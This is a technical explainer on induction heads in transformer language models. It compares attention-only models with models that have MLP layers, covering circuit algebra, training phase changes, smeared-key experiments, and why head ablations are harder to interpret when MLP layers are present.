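# Induction Heads in Transformers With and Without MLP Layers

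## The induction circuit in a two-layer attention-only transformer

An induction head is an attention head in a transformer language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If "Dudley Dursley" has already appeared in a text and "Dudley" appears again, the head raises the probability of "Dursley". In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues named these heads and worked out how they operate in very small transformers that have only attention layers. Real language models alternate attention layers with MLP layers, which contain most of their parameters.

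Three months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads account for most of the in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning here means that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more text to use, with no change to its weights. Their evidence was causal for small attention-only models but mostly correlational for large models with MLP layers. The proposal therefore depends heavily on whether the heads in the two kinds of model are the same, and comparing them requires a clear account of the simpler, attention-only case.

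### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 of them in the models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed). At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training lowers the next-token loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, measured in nats, and a probability of 0.98 gives a loss of 0.02.

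Each position has a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of several hundred numbers. Each layer reads the vector through a matrix and adds the result of its computation back in. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives probabilities. Because layers only add to the stream, whatever one layer writes stays there unless another layer writes its negative. The stream has hundreds of dimensions, so layers can write to separate subspaces without interfering with each other.

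Only attention layers move information from one position to another. An attention layer contains several heads working in parallel (typically twelve in these models), and each head has four matrices. Write x_i for the residual stream at position i, and let j run over i and all earlier positions. The head computes:

- a query at the current position, q_i = W_Q x_i
- a key at every position it can attend to, k_j = W_K x_j
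- a score for each pair, s_ij = q_i · k_j, which softmax over j converts into attention weights a_ij that sum to 1
- a value at every position, v_j = W_V x_j
- an output, W_O Σ_j a_ij v_j, which the head adds to x_i.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices act only in pairs. The product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K determines where the head attends, and the product W_OV = W_O W_V determines what information it moves from there. They call the pathways through these products the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The explanation of induction heads relies on the two circuits being separable.

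An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number (one per neuron) through a nonlinear function, and projects the result back into the residual stream. The layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

### Why the MLP layers came out

Elhage and colleagues removed the MLP layers partly because attention heads posed problems that had not come up in earlier interpretability work on image models, and studying the heads alone allowed a cleaner treatment. They also removed the layers because, as they acknowledged, they had tried to understand MLP neurons and mostly failed.

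Without MLP layers, a transformer is almost linear once its attention weights are fixed. If you run the model once, record every attention weight, and hold those weights constant, the remaining computation is a chain of matrix multiplications, so the logits are a linear function of the input tokens. Layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each read, makes this only approximately true. Elhage and colleagues merged most of it into the neighbouring matrices and treated the rest as a variable scale factor. The chain is a product of sums, so it can be multiplied out into a sum of separate paths from input token to output logit, each with its own matrix that a researcher can inspect.

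A transformer with no layers has only one path, the unembedding times the embedding, W_U W_E. This path predicts the next token from the current one alone, so at best it approximates how often one token follows another in the training data, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each attention head adds another path. With an MLP layer in between, we could not multiply the model out into separate paths, because a nonlinear function of a sum is not generally the sum of the function applied to each term.

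An attention-only model leaves out the MLP layers, which hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. It also doesn't fully explain the remaining third, because many attention heads in a full model read from MLP layers or write to them. Elhage and colleagues called the omission of MLP layers a major weakness of their work.

### What counts as an induction head

The 2021 work described a cluster of heads that behaved alike and had similar weights, without drawing an exact line around them. Olsson and colleagues supplied a definition the following year, and they made it a matter of behaviour alone. Show the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated. An induction head is one that does two things on such a sequence:

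- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that came right after an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of whichever token it attends to.

The prefix-matching score uses a sequence of 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeated four times with a start token at the very beginning. The score is the average attention that the head places, from each token in a repeat, on the positions where an induction head should look. The copying score also uses 25 random tokens. The head's output is passed directly through the unembedding, the mean logit is subtracted, and only the increases are kept. The score is the attended token's share of the total increase, rescaled so that −1 means the head raises only other tokens and 1 means it raises only the attended one. Both scores are averages over ten sequences.

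The test uses random tokens because in ordinary text a head could attend to "Dursley" just because it is the sort of word that follows "Mrs", regardless of what came earlier in the passage. A random sequence has no such pattern, so a head can score well only by using the repetition. Heads fall on a continuum, though in practice a distinct group scores far above chance.

A behavioural test is useful because it can be run on any transformer, including those whose weights nobody can interpret. However, a high score shows that a head does induction, but not how. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues compared the scores with measures computed directly from the weights, and the two agreed well.

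### The circuit, step by step

To predict what follows the second A in the sequence A B … A, the induction circuit needs two heads in different layers.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it. At B's position it attends to A, and its OV circuit adds a copy of A's identity to B's residual stream, which then holds B in one subspace and "preceded by A" in another. The head does this for every pair of neighbouring tokens, whether or not any token repeats later.

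In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at the last position from the token there, A. It forms its keys from the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to, so each key encodes the preceding token. The key at B's position therefore encodes A. The query for A matches this key, so the head attends to B's position.

The head then copies B. Its OV circuit takes B's own identity, rather than the information shifted from the previous token, and moves it to the last position, where it raises B's logit. B's identity has almost no effect on where the head attends. When the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the start token, whose value vector is small, so it contributes almost nothing.

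A head can attend to the previous token because Elhage and colleagues' models add sinusoidal position signals just before computing queries and keys. Shifting such a signal by one position rotates it, and W_QK can learn that rotation.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes three ways an earlier head can feed a later one: its output can pass through the later head's query matrix (Q-composition), key matrix (K-composition) or value matrix (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what it moves and makes the pair behave like a single "virtual" head. The induction circuit uses K-composition. A variant based on Q-composition also exists, and GPT-2 appears to use it, but it needs heads to carry position information from token to token. The illustrated guide *Induction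 heads* explains that this is hard for models that keep position signals out of their values, as the models here do.

To find the composition in a trained model, Elhage and colleagues multiplied an earlier head's W_OV by a later head's W_QK and measured the size of the product relative to the sizes of its factors, minus what random matrices would give. The first published diagram of their two-layer model, which contained a software bug, showed significant K-composition with only one first-layer head and no other notable composition. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

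Their check on V-composition did not depend on the faulty code. They fixed the attention patterns and removed every path through two heads' OV circuits, and the loss barely changed. Most of the reduction in loss came from individual second-layer heads.

### Four tokens in numbers

Consider the sequence A B C A. From the last position a head can attend to four places, including its own. Only B has an A before it, so suppose the induction head gives B a score of 5 and everything else 0. Softmax turns the 5 into e⁵ ≈ 148.4 and each 0 into 1, and the attention on B is

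148.4 / (148.4 + 3) ≈ 0.98.

With no match anywhere, all four scores are 0 and B gets 0.25.

Suppose that copying adds 4 to a token's logit for each full unit of attention, and that the vocabulary holds only A, B and C, whose logits are otherwise equal. With the match, B's logit rises by 3.92 while those of A and C barely change, and B's probability is 0.96. Without the match, the head spreads its attention evenly over the four positions. A's logit rises twice as much as B's because A occurs twice, and B's probability is only 0.21. If B comes next, the loss is 0.04 nats with the match and 1.55 without it.

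In a text with 500 positions, a match with a score of 5 receives only 23% of the attention, and the head would need a score of about 10 to get back to 98%. Repeated matches divide the attention between them. In the sequence A B A C A, with a score of 5 on both B and C, each receives just under half.

### The algebra of matching and copying

The same story can be written as a matrix, which is how Elhage and colleagues tested it on real weights. Let t_j be the token at position j, written as a vector with a 1 in that token's slot and 0 everywhere else. After the first layer, the residual stream at position j contains

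W_E t_j + W_OV^prev W_E t_(j−1) + (outputs of the other first-layer heads),

where W_OV^prev belongs to the previous-token head and, for simplicity, that head attends entirely to the previous token. The induction head's score between positions i and j is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j. Multiply this out and one of the terms pairs the current token's plain embedding, on the query side, with the previous-token head's message on the key side:

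t_iᵀ W t_(j−1), where W = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^prev W_E.

Elhage and colleagues write this term as Id ⊗ A_prev ⊗ W. The first factor, Id, is the identity, so the query uses the token at its own position. The second, A_prev, is an attention pattern that moves information forward one position, so the key uses the token before the source position. The third, W, compares the query and the key. It is a table with one row and one column per vocabulary token, and its entry for (a, b) is the score that current token a gives to any position whose preceding token is b. For an induction head, the large entries must lie on the diagonal, where a and b are the same.

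A separate matrix, M = W_U W_OV W_E, describes copying by giving the effect of each attended token on each output logit. Its diagonal should again be large, so that attending to B raises the logit for B.

With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarised the tables by their eigenvalues. A vector v is an eigenvector of M, with eigenvalue λ, if Mv = λv. The vector represents a weighted mixture of tokens, such as plural nouns against singular ones. If λ is positive, attending to that mixture raises the logits of the same mixture, which is copying. Similarly, if v is an eigenvector of W, putting it on both the query and key sides gives a score of vᵀWv = λ|v|², so a positive λ favours attention between matching mixtures. The eigenvalues of each table also add up to the sum of its diagonal, so if they are mostly positive, tokens on average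 match themselves (for W) or promote themselves (for M).

Positive eigenvalues show only that tokens raise their own logits on average, so a particular token may still lower its own. For example, a two-token table with rows (4, 3) and (−2, −1), where each column gives the effects of one attended token, has eigenvalues 1 and 2. But attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Elhage and colleagues knew of such cases and treated positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, but not proof. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so a large majority of one sign is unlikely to be an accident.

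They plotted each head by how positive its two sets of eigenvalues were, and every induction head was strongly positive on both. Selecting those heads for their amount of K-composition did not guarantee this result, because a large matrix product need not have positive eigenvalues and the selection did not favour heads with copying OV circuits.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer small enough for its weights to fit in a single figure. It had one head per layer, 32 tokens and 32 positions, and its synthetic task was to recall the label that had followed a given item. A line of entries just off the diagonal dominates the first layer's weights and makes each position attend to the one before it. The second layer matches the current token against what the first layer retrieved, and the output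 matrix returns the token that the second layer attended to. They left out MLP layers because these are neither necessary nor useful for recalling labels, but that doesn't settle much about natural text, where a model has much else to predict. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) found the same arrangement on another synthetic task with nine heads in each layer. Previous-token heads formed in the first layer and induction heads in the second, both just as the loss dropped.

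### Why one attention layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the score between two positions depends on the token at each of them and on where they are. It cannot depend on the token before the source, because nothing has yet written that token's identity there. Olsson and colleagues give this as the reason that induction requires composition, and a pair of sequences shows it:

A B C D A
C B A D A

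From the final A, induction calls for attention to B in the upper sequence and to D in the lower one. But B sits in the second position in both, and D in the fourth position in both, so a first-layer head gives each of them the same score in either sequence. Swapping A and C can change how much attention is left over for B and D, but never the ratio between them. No single head can prefer B in one case and D in the other. (There is also a formal lower bound on how large a one-layer transformer would have to be to do induction.)

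One-layer models instead learn many rules of the form "if A appeared somewhere earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely", which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. Many of these rules are a crude form of copying. By the eigenvalue measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model mainly copied, attending to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and making them more likely. In a few cases this comes close to induction. For example, the name "Ralph" is one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one. Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph".

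Such rules rest on statistics from the training data about which tokens go together. A head determines where to attend separately from what to output, so it cannot treat all three tokens jointly. If it raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" by mistake. The two-layer circuit does not need statistics about which tokens go together. Elhage and colleagues gave their model a random sequence repeated three times, unlike anything in its training data, and the induction heads still attended to the correct positions.

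Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture so that each head mixes the key at every position with the key at the previous position, in a proportion the head learns. This gives a single layer the shifted keys that would otherwise require a previous-token head in an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change acquired the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack. Ordinary one-layer models therefore fall short because they lack access to the preceding token, which models usually gain through an additional layer.

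### How well the simple account fits

Elhage and colleagues examined one two-layer model closely. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported an independent check in a comment published alongside the 2022 paper. Redwood trained its own two-layer attention-only transformers and reliably found previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each. The previous-token head wrote to a fresh subspace, and the induction head's QK matrix mapped this information back to the ordinary token embedding, as a large diagonal in W requires.

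Olsson and colleagues report that Scherlis then measured how much of each head's usefulness the simple description captures. Ablating a head, which means deleting its output, raises the loss. Redwood left the head in place but replaced its learned attention scores with an idealised rule, and measured how much of that increase in loss was reversed. For the previous-token head, the rule "always attend to the previous token" reversed 99% of the increase. For the induction head, the rule "attend to the first token and to exact A B … A matches" reversed about 65%. Allowing longer matches, such as A B C … A B → C, reversed another 10%.

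The theory describes the previous-token head almost exactly. It describes the induction head less completely, because about a quarter of that head's benefit depends on finer choices about where to attend.

A stricter follow-up, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tested the circuit's wiring in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. It considered only tokens after which induction tends to predict better than word-pair statistics. The method replaces every input that is irrelevant under a hypothesis with the same quantity computed on an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should hardly change. Feeding the induction heads only unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The percentages below are the share of that 0.053 increase that each hypothesis recovers. Each of the first three columns tests one input to the induction heads on its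 own.

| What the induction heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit: plain embeddings for queries and values, the previous-token head for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, with their attention patterns taken from an unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| As above, with the last three tokens available to queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
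| As above, with the previous-token head and the heads that attend to copies of the current token left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

The textbook circuit on its own recovers barely a third. The queries recover the least, largely because three first-layer heads attend mainly to the current token or to earlier copies of it, and add a transformed version of its embedding to the residual stream. The induction head reads the current token's identity in this altered form as well as the original one. When those three heads were treated as if they always attended to the current token, the queries recovered 97% and the whole circuit 86%. So the query carries A, as the theory requires, but by several routes. The remaining shortfall comes from matching on more than one preceding token and from irregularities in the previous-token head, which, for example, skips over the apostrophe in "I've" when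 the tokeniser splits the word in two.

These findings should not have been surprising, because Elhage and colleagues had presented K-composition with one previous-token head as the minimal way to build an induction head, and had described other models that match further back. The people who ran the scrubbing test also asked some of the 2022 paper's authors to guess the result, and their guesses were roughly right.

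The copying step is an idealisation too. *How do induction heads actually work in transformers* points out that a head in a small model may have only 32 dimensions to carry the identity of one token out of tens of thousands, so some loss seems unavoidable. Its experiments on another two-layer attention-only model placed random pairs A B in a random context and measured how much more likely B became after the second A. The boost was substantial for almost every token, but its size varied a lot between tokens. Tokens with unembedding vectors close to B's also got a boost, which exceeded that of random tokens by roughly half as much as B's did. The rule "A B … A → B, whatever A and B are" is therefore approximately right.

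These departures all occur in models without MLP layers. So if an induction head in a full language model matches several tokens at once, or reads A's identity indirectly, the model's MLP layers are not necessarily the cause.

But the method that produced this account can't be used on models with MLP layers. With an MLP layer between the two attention layers, the term Id ⊗ A_prev ⊗ W remains, because the previous-token head's output still reaches the induction head's keys through the residual stream. The MLP layer, however, adds a nonlinear function of everything the first layer gathered at that position, which no fixed table of token pairs can describe. Olsson and colleagues said in 2022 that they could not reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers. They could still test such models on repeated random tokens, and they found heads that pass. The remaining questions are whether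 these heads pass the test in the same way as those in attention-only models, and whether as much depends on them.

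## The phase change measured in both kinds of model

Olsson and colleagues ran the repeated-random-token test throughout training on small models with and without MLP layers, and on much larger models, all with MLP layers. They also tracked each model's loss. Models with and without MLP layers developed alike by almost every measure. The main weakness of the comparison is that each model was trained only once.

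### The models

The twelve small models form two series, each with models of one to six layers. One series has only attention layers, and the other also has MLP layers. All the models have a residual stream of 768 dimensions, 12 heads per layer, a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and a context window of 8,192 tokens. They trained for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text.

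A third series consists of six "full-scale" models that Anthropic, the AI company behind the research, also used for other projects. All six have MLP layers, and the deeper ones are also wider.

| Series | MLP layers | Layers | Parameters, excluding embeddings | Checkpoints per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attention-only | No | 1 to 6 | about 2 to 14 million | 200 |
| Small with MLP layers | Yes | 1 to 6 | about 7 to 42 million | 200 |
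| Full-scale | Yes | 4 to 40 | 13 million to 13 billion | 14 or 15 |

The two small series match in depth and width but not in parameter count. At this width, an attention layer has about 2.4 million parameters and an MLP layer of the usual size has about 4.7 million, so adding MLP layers triples the total. If the models were matched by parameter count instead, the six-layer attention-only model would pair with the two-layer MLP model, at about 14 million each. Both went through the phase change, so the main result doesn't depend on the pairing, though finer differences might.

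Olsson and colleagues also trained both small series again on internet books alone, and trained four models for an experiment with "smeared" keys, for a total of 34 models.

### What the two kinds of model have in common

In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training. Before the phase change, the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 nats easier to predict than the 50th. Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats easier, which corresponds to an in-context learning score of −0.4. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 49% more probability at position 500 than at position 50, on a geometric average. The loss also kept falling as the context grew longer, whereas before the change it had largely stopped improving around the 50th token.

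The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose sharply in the same window. The loss curve also has a bump there, a short stretch where the loss falls faster than just before or after. The loss is an average over many tokens, so a change has to affect many predictions to be visible in it.

Olsson and colleagues compared the models' predictions in more detail. They picked one token from each of 10,000 texts and recorded every checkpoint's loss on each token. Principal component analysis finds the two directions in which these lists of 10,000 losses vary most. Plotted along these directions, each model's checkpoints form a path that turns abruptly during the phase change. All twelve small models are plotted on the same plane, so the paths of the two series can be compared directly, and they look similar.

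In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, the models get much better during the phase change at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which appears several times. They get worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". An induction head would produce both effects. Olsson and colleagues point out that this is only one passage, but they saw the same kind of change in all their models.

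One-layer models are the exception. They have no induction heads, no bump and no turn, and they never acquire much in-context learning. Adding an MLP layer doesn't help, because it comes after the only attention layer and so can't put the preceding token into the heads' keys.

The phase change also developed in the same way in the models trained on books alone. Models that shared a dataset saw the same examples in the same order, so results from one dataset could not rule out that something peculiar to one stretch of it had caused the change in all of them at once.

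However, two models can have the same in-context learning score for different reasons. The score is the difference between two losses, so anything that lowers both equally leaves it unchanged. Olsson and colleagues found about the same score in a two-layer model and in the one with 13 billion parameters, which they considered one of their strangest results. The large models still differed only slightly when they compared the loss at the last token in the context, at position 8,192, with the loss at various earlier tokens. The large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. The later improvement of 0.4 nats is probably harder for them to achieve, since they start from a lower loss. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence that MLP layers make no difference to how a model uses its context.

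Measurements on the weights are more informative about the circuit itself. In both small series, Olsson and colleagues computed the matching table W for every earlier head and averaged the results, giving more weight to heads that attend more consistently to the previous token. They then tracked the sum of the table's diagonal, which measures how strongly tokens match themselves, during training. They described the results as essentially the same for the MLP and attention-only series. This suggests that K-composition with a previous-token head still occurs in models with MLP layers. But the sum leaves out anything the MLP layers contribute to the match, so it can't show that the rest of the circuit is unchanged.

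### When the phase change happens

Olsson and colleagues give two ranges for when the phase change happens and don't reconcile them. Their general account puts it between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, while their description of how they trained the small models puts it at roughly 1 to 3 billion. The second range is probably the better one for the small models. It fits their remark that they reduced weight decay at about 5 billion tokens, well after the phase change.

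The checkpoints for the full-scale models are too sparse to show exactly when the change happened. Olsson and colleagues saved these models each time the number of steps doubled. In the models with up to 16 layers, that gives checkpoints at about 1.1, 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, and only one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. A change at 2.5 billion tokens would look the same as one at 4 billion. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that seeing two things change together is less surprising with only 15 points in time.

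In the small models, the window from 1 to 3 billion tokens also overlaps with warm-up, the standard practice of gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training. Warm-up lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens, so it covers the first quarter of the window. Elsewhere in the paper, Olsson and colleagues state that the phase change doesn't appear to correspond to any scheduled change, including warm-up, but this is true only of the later window.

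Warm-up is unlikely to have caused the phase change, since one-layer models had the same schedule and showed no phase change. But it might have made the phase change happen at similar times in the two series. If induction heads can't form in either kind of model until the learning rate is high enough, they will form at about the same time in both, even if MLP layers would otherwise speed them up or slow them down.

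There is another reason to expect similar timing. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the training set-up of models built like GPT-2, which have MLP layers. They found that the number of tokens before induction heads emerge depends on the number of sequences in each training step, B, and the number of tokens in each sequence, C:

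N ≈ e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

Model size made no significant difference from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues' two small series had the same B and C, so the formula would predict the phase change at the same point in training for both. If the formula also holds for models without MLP layers, the shared timing is only weak evidence that the same circuit is forming in both series.

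However, the formula's estimate is too early for the small models. They saw about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, for which the formula gives roughly 0.4 billion tokens, but the window opens at 1 billion. The long warm-up may partly explain the gap, as may the context length, which is four times the longest that Aoyama and colleagues tried in their own training runs. The training data also matter. In public models with about a billion active parameters, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that the induction circuit reached its final size at around 6 billion tokens on one dataset and at 20 to 23 billion on another.

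### Smeared keys

So far the evidence is that several things change together. The experiment with mixed keys, which gave one-layer models in-context learning, goes further, because it also tests whether making induction easier brings the phase change forward. In these "smeared-key" models, head h replaces its key at position j with a mixture:

k_j^h ← σ(α^h) k_j^h + (1 − σ(α^h)) k_(j−1)^h.

The head learns the number α^h, and the sigmoid function σ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. At 1, the head is an ordinary attention head. At 0, each position carries the key of the token before it, so in the sequence A B … A, the position of B carries A's key and the query for A matches it. At 0.5, the query matches the earlier A and the B after it equally well, so a head that does clean induction needs a proportion close to 0.

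The one-layer model with smeared keys acquired its in-context learning in a phase change, and the two-layer model with smeared keys went through the change earlier than its ordinary control. Olsson and colleagues reasoned that if induction heads were only one of several causes, part of the improvement might have come early and the rest at the usual time. They took the results as evidence that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning.

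The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change even though it has no second attention layer. Learning to pass information between attention layers is therefore not necessary for the phase change. They suggest that the phase change may be the point at which a model learns this general skill, with induction heads as just one product of it. The skill could still matter in larger models, which have many more heads and more ways to combine them.

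It isn't clear whether any of the smeared-key models had MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues say only that these models had the same proportions and training as "the small models", which is their name for both series. In their note on who did what, they credit Nelson Elhage with creating "the attention-only models and the smeared-key models", which may mean that the smeared-key models had no MLP layers either. Yet they rate the experiment as medium-strength evidence for small models of both kinds, and as weak evidence for large ones. They present results only for models with one and two layers, although they also mention an earlier change in larger models. Unless the smeared-key models had MLP layers, the rating for small MLP models is based on an analogy with attention-only ones.

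### Where the heads sit, and what remained unexplained

The clearest difference between the series is the location of the induction heads. In the attention-only models they form in the last layer. In the small MLP models with five and six layers, more of them form in the second-to-last. In the full-scale models they form earlier still, and at 24 and 40 layers most of them are in the first half of the model. (Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the same criterion to the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found likely induction heads mostly from the middle layers onward.)

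One possible reason is that a model with MLP layers can do more with an induction head's output before making its prediction. Olsson and colleagues made a similar guess about one head in layer 7 of the 40-layer model. This head passes the induction test and also helps translate between English, French and German. It attends to the matching word in the other language but doesn't always raise the logit of the translation directly, so they suspect that later layers complete the translation.

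Only the small models with five and six layers show how MLP layers might affect the location of induction heads, because they have attention-only counterparts of the same depth. The full-scale models all have MLP layers. They also differ from the small models in width and training data, and some of their heads can attend only to nearby tokens. Their induction heads may sit earlier just because more layers follow them.

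Olsson and colleagues also list several oddities that they couldn't explain:

- In the six-layer attention-only model, an unusual head develops in the second half of training. It isn't an induction head, but removing it changes the model's predictions in much the same way as undoing the phase change would.
- In the four-layer MLP model, the effects of removing single heads are far less sharply peaked than in any other model.
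- The six-layer MLP model has a sudden spike in its loss during training.
- The same six-layer model has one induction head that seems to reduce in-context learning, since removing it has the opposite effect to removing the others.
- In full-scale models with more than 16 layers, a few heads attend where an induction head should but have negative copying scores.

The loss also falls more slowly in small models than in large ones before the phase change, but faster in small models after it.

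Three of the four oddities in the small models appear in the MLP series. With one run of each model, we can't tell whether the MLP layers or the random starting weights caused them.

### Two heads that formed at different times

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only transformer four times with different random seeds. The model had about 3 million parameters and eight heads per layer. Two runs produced two induction heads and two previous-token heads, while the other two produced one of each. Because the number of induction heads can double between runs of the same architecture, a one-layer shift in some heads between two single runs is weak evidence.

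They also found that the phase change can hide a sequence of smaller events. In one of the runs with two induction heads, the second head formed several thousand steps after the first. At about 100,000 tokens per step, that is a delay of several hundred million tokens in a run of roughly 5 billion.

The finding came from the refined local learning coefficient, which estimates how complex a part of the model is. To compute it, Wang and colleagues randomly nudged one head's weights, keeping them close to their trained values, and measured the average rise in loss. A larger rise means the loss constrains those weights more tightly, so specifying them takes more information. They repeated this at many points in training, using text or computer code to measure the loss. On code from GitHub, the curves for the two induction heads bent and peaked at different times.

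They checked the result with the in-context learning score. If you replace one induction head's output with its average, the score mostly reflects the other head's ability, so the time of its drop shows when that other head forms. The two drops came at different times, in line with the learning coefficients. The heads had also specialised, with the later one contributing more to repeated patterns in code, with their punctuation and special characters.

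Olsson and colleagues' small models had 12 heads per layer, and their phase change lasted about 2 billion tokens, long enough for heads to form one after another. Their whole-model curves would not show whether MLP layers change the order in which heads form or the time between them. Two models could have the same bump and the same final score even if their heads formed in a quite different order.

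### Later experiments train one kind of model at a time

The natural follow-up would be to train matched pairs of language models, with and without MLP layers, using several seeds and a schedule in which warm-up ends well before any induction heads form. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this while following induction heads through training on natural text. More recent experiments on how these heads emerge tend to train only one kind of model. Muşat and colleagues left out MLP layers, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses the same 3-million-parameter attention-only transformer that Wang and colleagues studied. Aoyama and colleagues studied only models with MLP layers.

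The study closest in design is *Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026), which compares matched pairs of models that differ in training objective, not in MLP layers. One model in each pair predicts the next token, and the other is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens using the text on both sides. All the models are attention-only, with one to three layers and three seeds for each combination.

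They measured how much more probable the correct token becomes when a random sequence repeats. This increase stayed near zero in one-layer models but rose abruptly in two- and three-layer models after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 steps, or about 0.5 to 1.6 billion tokens. The rise came earlier in the diffusion models than in the ordinary ones, so changing the training objective and the attention pattern can shift the timing even when the layers are the same. A matched comparison of models with and without MLP layers could detect this kind of difference.

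The need for a second layer and the abruptness of the change are therefore consistent across several seeds in attention-only models. For models with MLP layers, Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their training set-ups with three seeds each, and the point of emergence barely varied across seeds. But the two sets of experiments used different data, batch sizes and context lengths, so the timing of the change can't be compared directly between them. Catruna and Radoi raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10,000 steps, so the warm-up overlaps with the start of the jump in their models too.

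## Why removing heads proves less when MLP layers are present

Training curves can show that induction heads and in-context learning appear together, but not that the heads cause in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues tested this by ablating heads in their small models one at a time and measuring the loss again, and they regard these ablations as by far their strongest evidence. The change in loss measures a head's contribution almost directly in an attention-only model, but less directly in a model with MLP layers, where it also depends on how the neurons after the head respond to its removal.

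### Two kinds of ablation

In a full ablation, you run the model once with the head's output replaced by zeros. This changes the input to every later layer, so later heads compute new queries, keys and values and may attend to different positions.

A pattern-preserving ablation takes two runs:

1. Run the intact model, save every head's attention pattern and discard the logits.
2. Run the model again on the same text with the head's output set to zero, and make every head use its saved pattern.

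Later heads then attend exactly where they did before, although what they move from there may change.

If you fully ablate the previous-token head, the keys no longer encode the preceding token, so the induction head can't attend to B. If you instead preserve the attention patterns, the induction head still attends to B and copies it, so removing the previous-token head has little effect. A full ablation therefore attributes the same benefit to both heads, while a pattern-preserving one attributes it to the induction head. Olsson and colleagues used pattern-preserving ablations for their main results. They ran more than 50,000 ablations over the course of training, each on 10,000 texts.

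### Why the effects add up without MLP layers

In an attention-only model, the logits at a given position are

logits = (1/s) W_U (W_E t + Σ_h o_h),

where t is the current token, o_h is the output of head h at that position, and s is the scale factor from the final layer normalisation. The direct term, W_U W_E t, depends only on the current token, so it can't use the context. All in-context learning must therefore come from the heads.

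With the attention patterns and s held fixed, zeroing a head subtracts exactly the terms for its own output and for any part of that output that later heads passed on through their values. If head a feeds head b in this way, the logits contain a term for a, a term for b and a shared term for the path through both. Removing either head removes the shared term, so adding the two effects counts it twice. Elhage and colleagues found that such paths hardly mattered in their two-layer model, so the single-head effects nearly add up to the total there.

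The logits add up in this way, but the loss doesn't. Suppose two heads each add 4 to the correct token's logit, and the only other token in the vocabulary has a logit of 0. The loss is almost zero with both heads, 0.02 nats with one and 0.69 with neither. Each head looks nearly useless when you remove it alone, even though there is no MLP layer. The in-context learning score is a difference between losses, so it has this problem in models with and without MLP layers.

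### How an MLP layer breaks the sum

Suppose an MLP layer's nonlinear function is ReLU(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Let heads a and b each write 1. The table compares a plain sum with two outputs that one or two neurons could produce.

| Output | Both heads | One head | Neither | Single effects added up | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
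| ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In the middle row, either head alone is enough to produce the full output, so removing one changes nothing. Single ablations therefore suggest that neither head matters. In the bottom row, both heads are needed to produce any output through the neuron. Removing either one removes all of the output, so the two effects add up to twice the total output.

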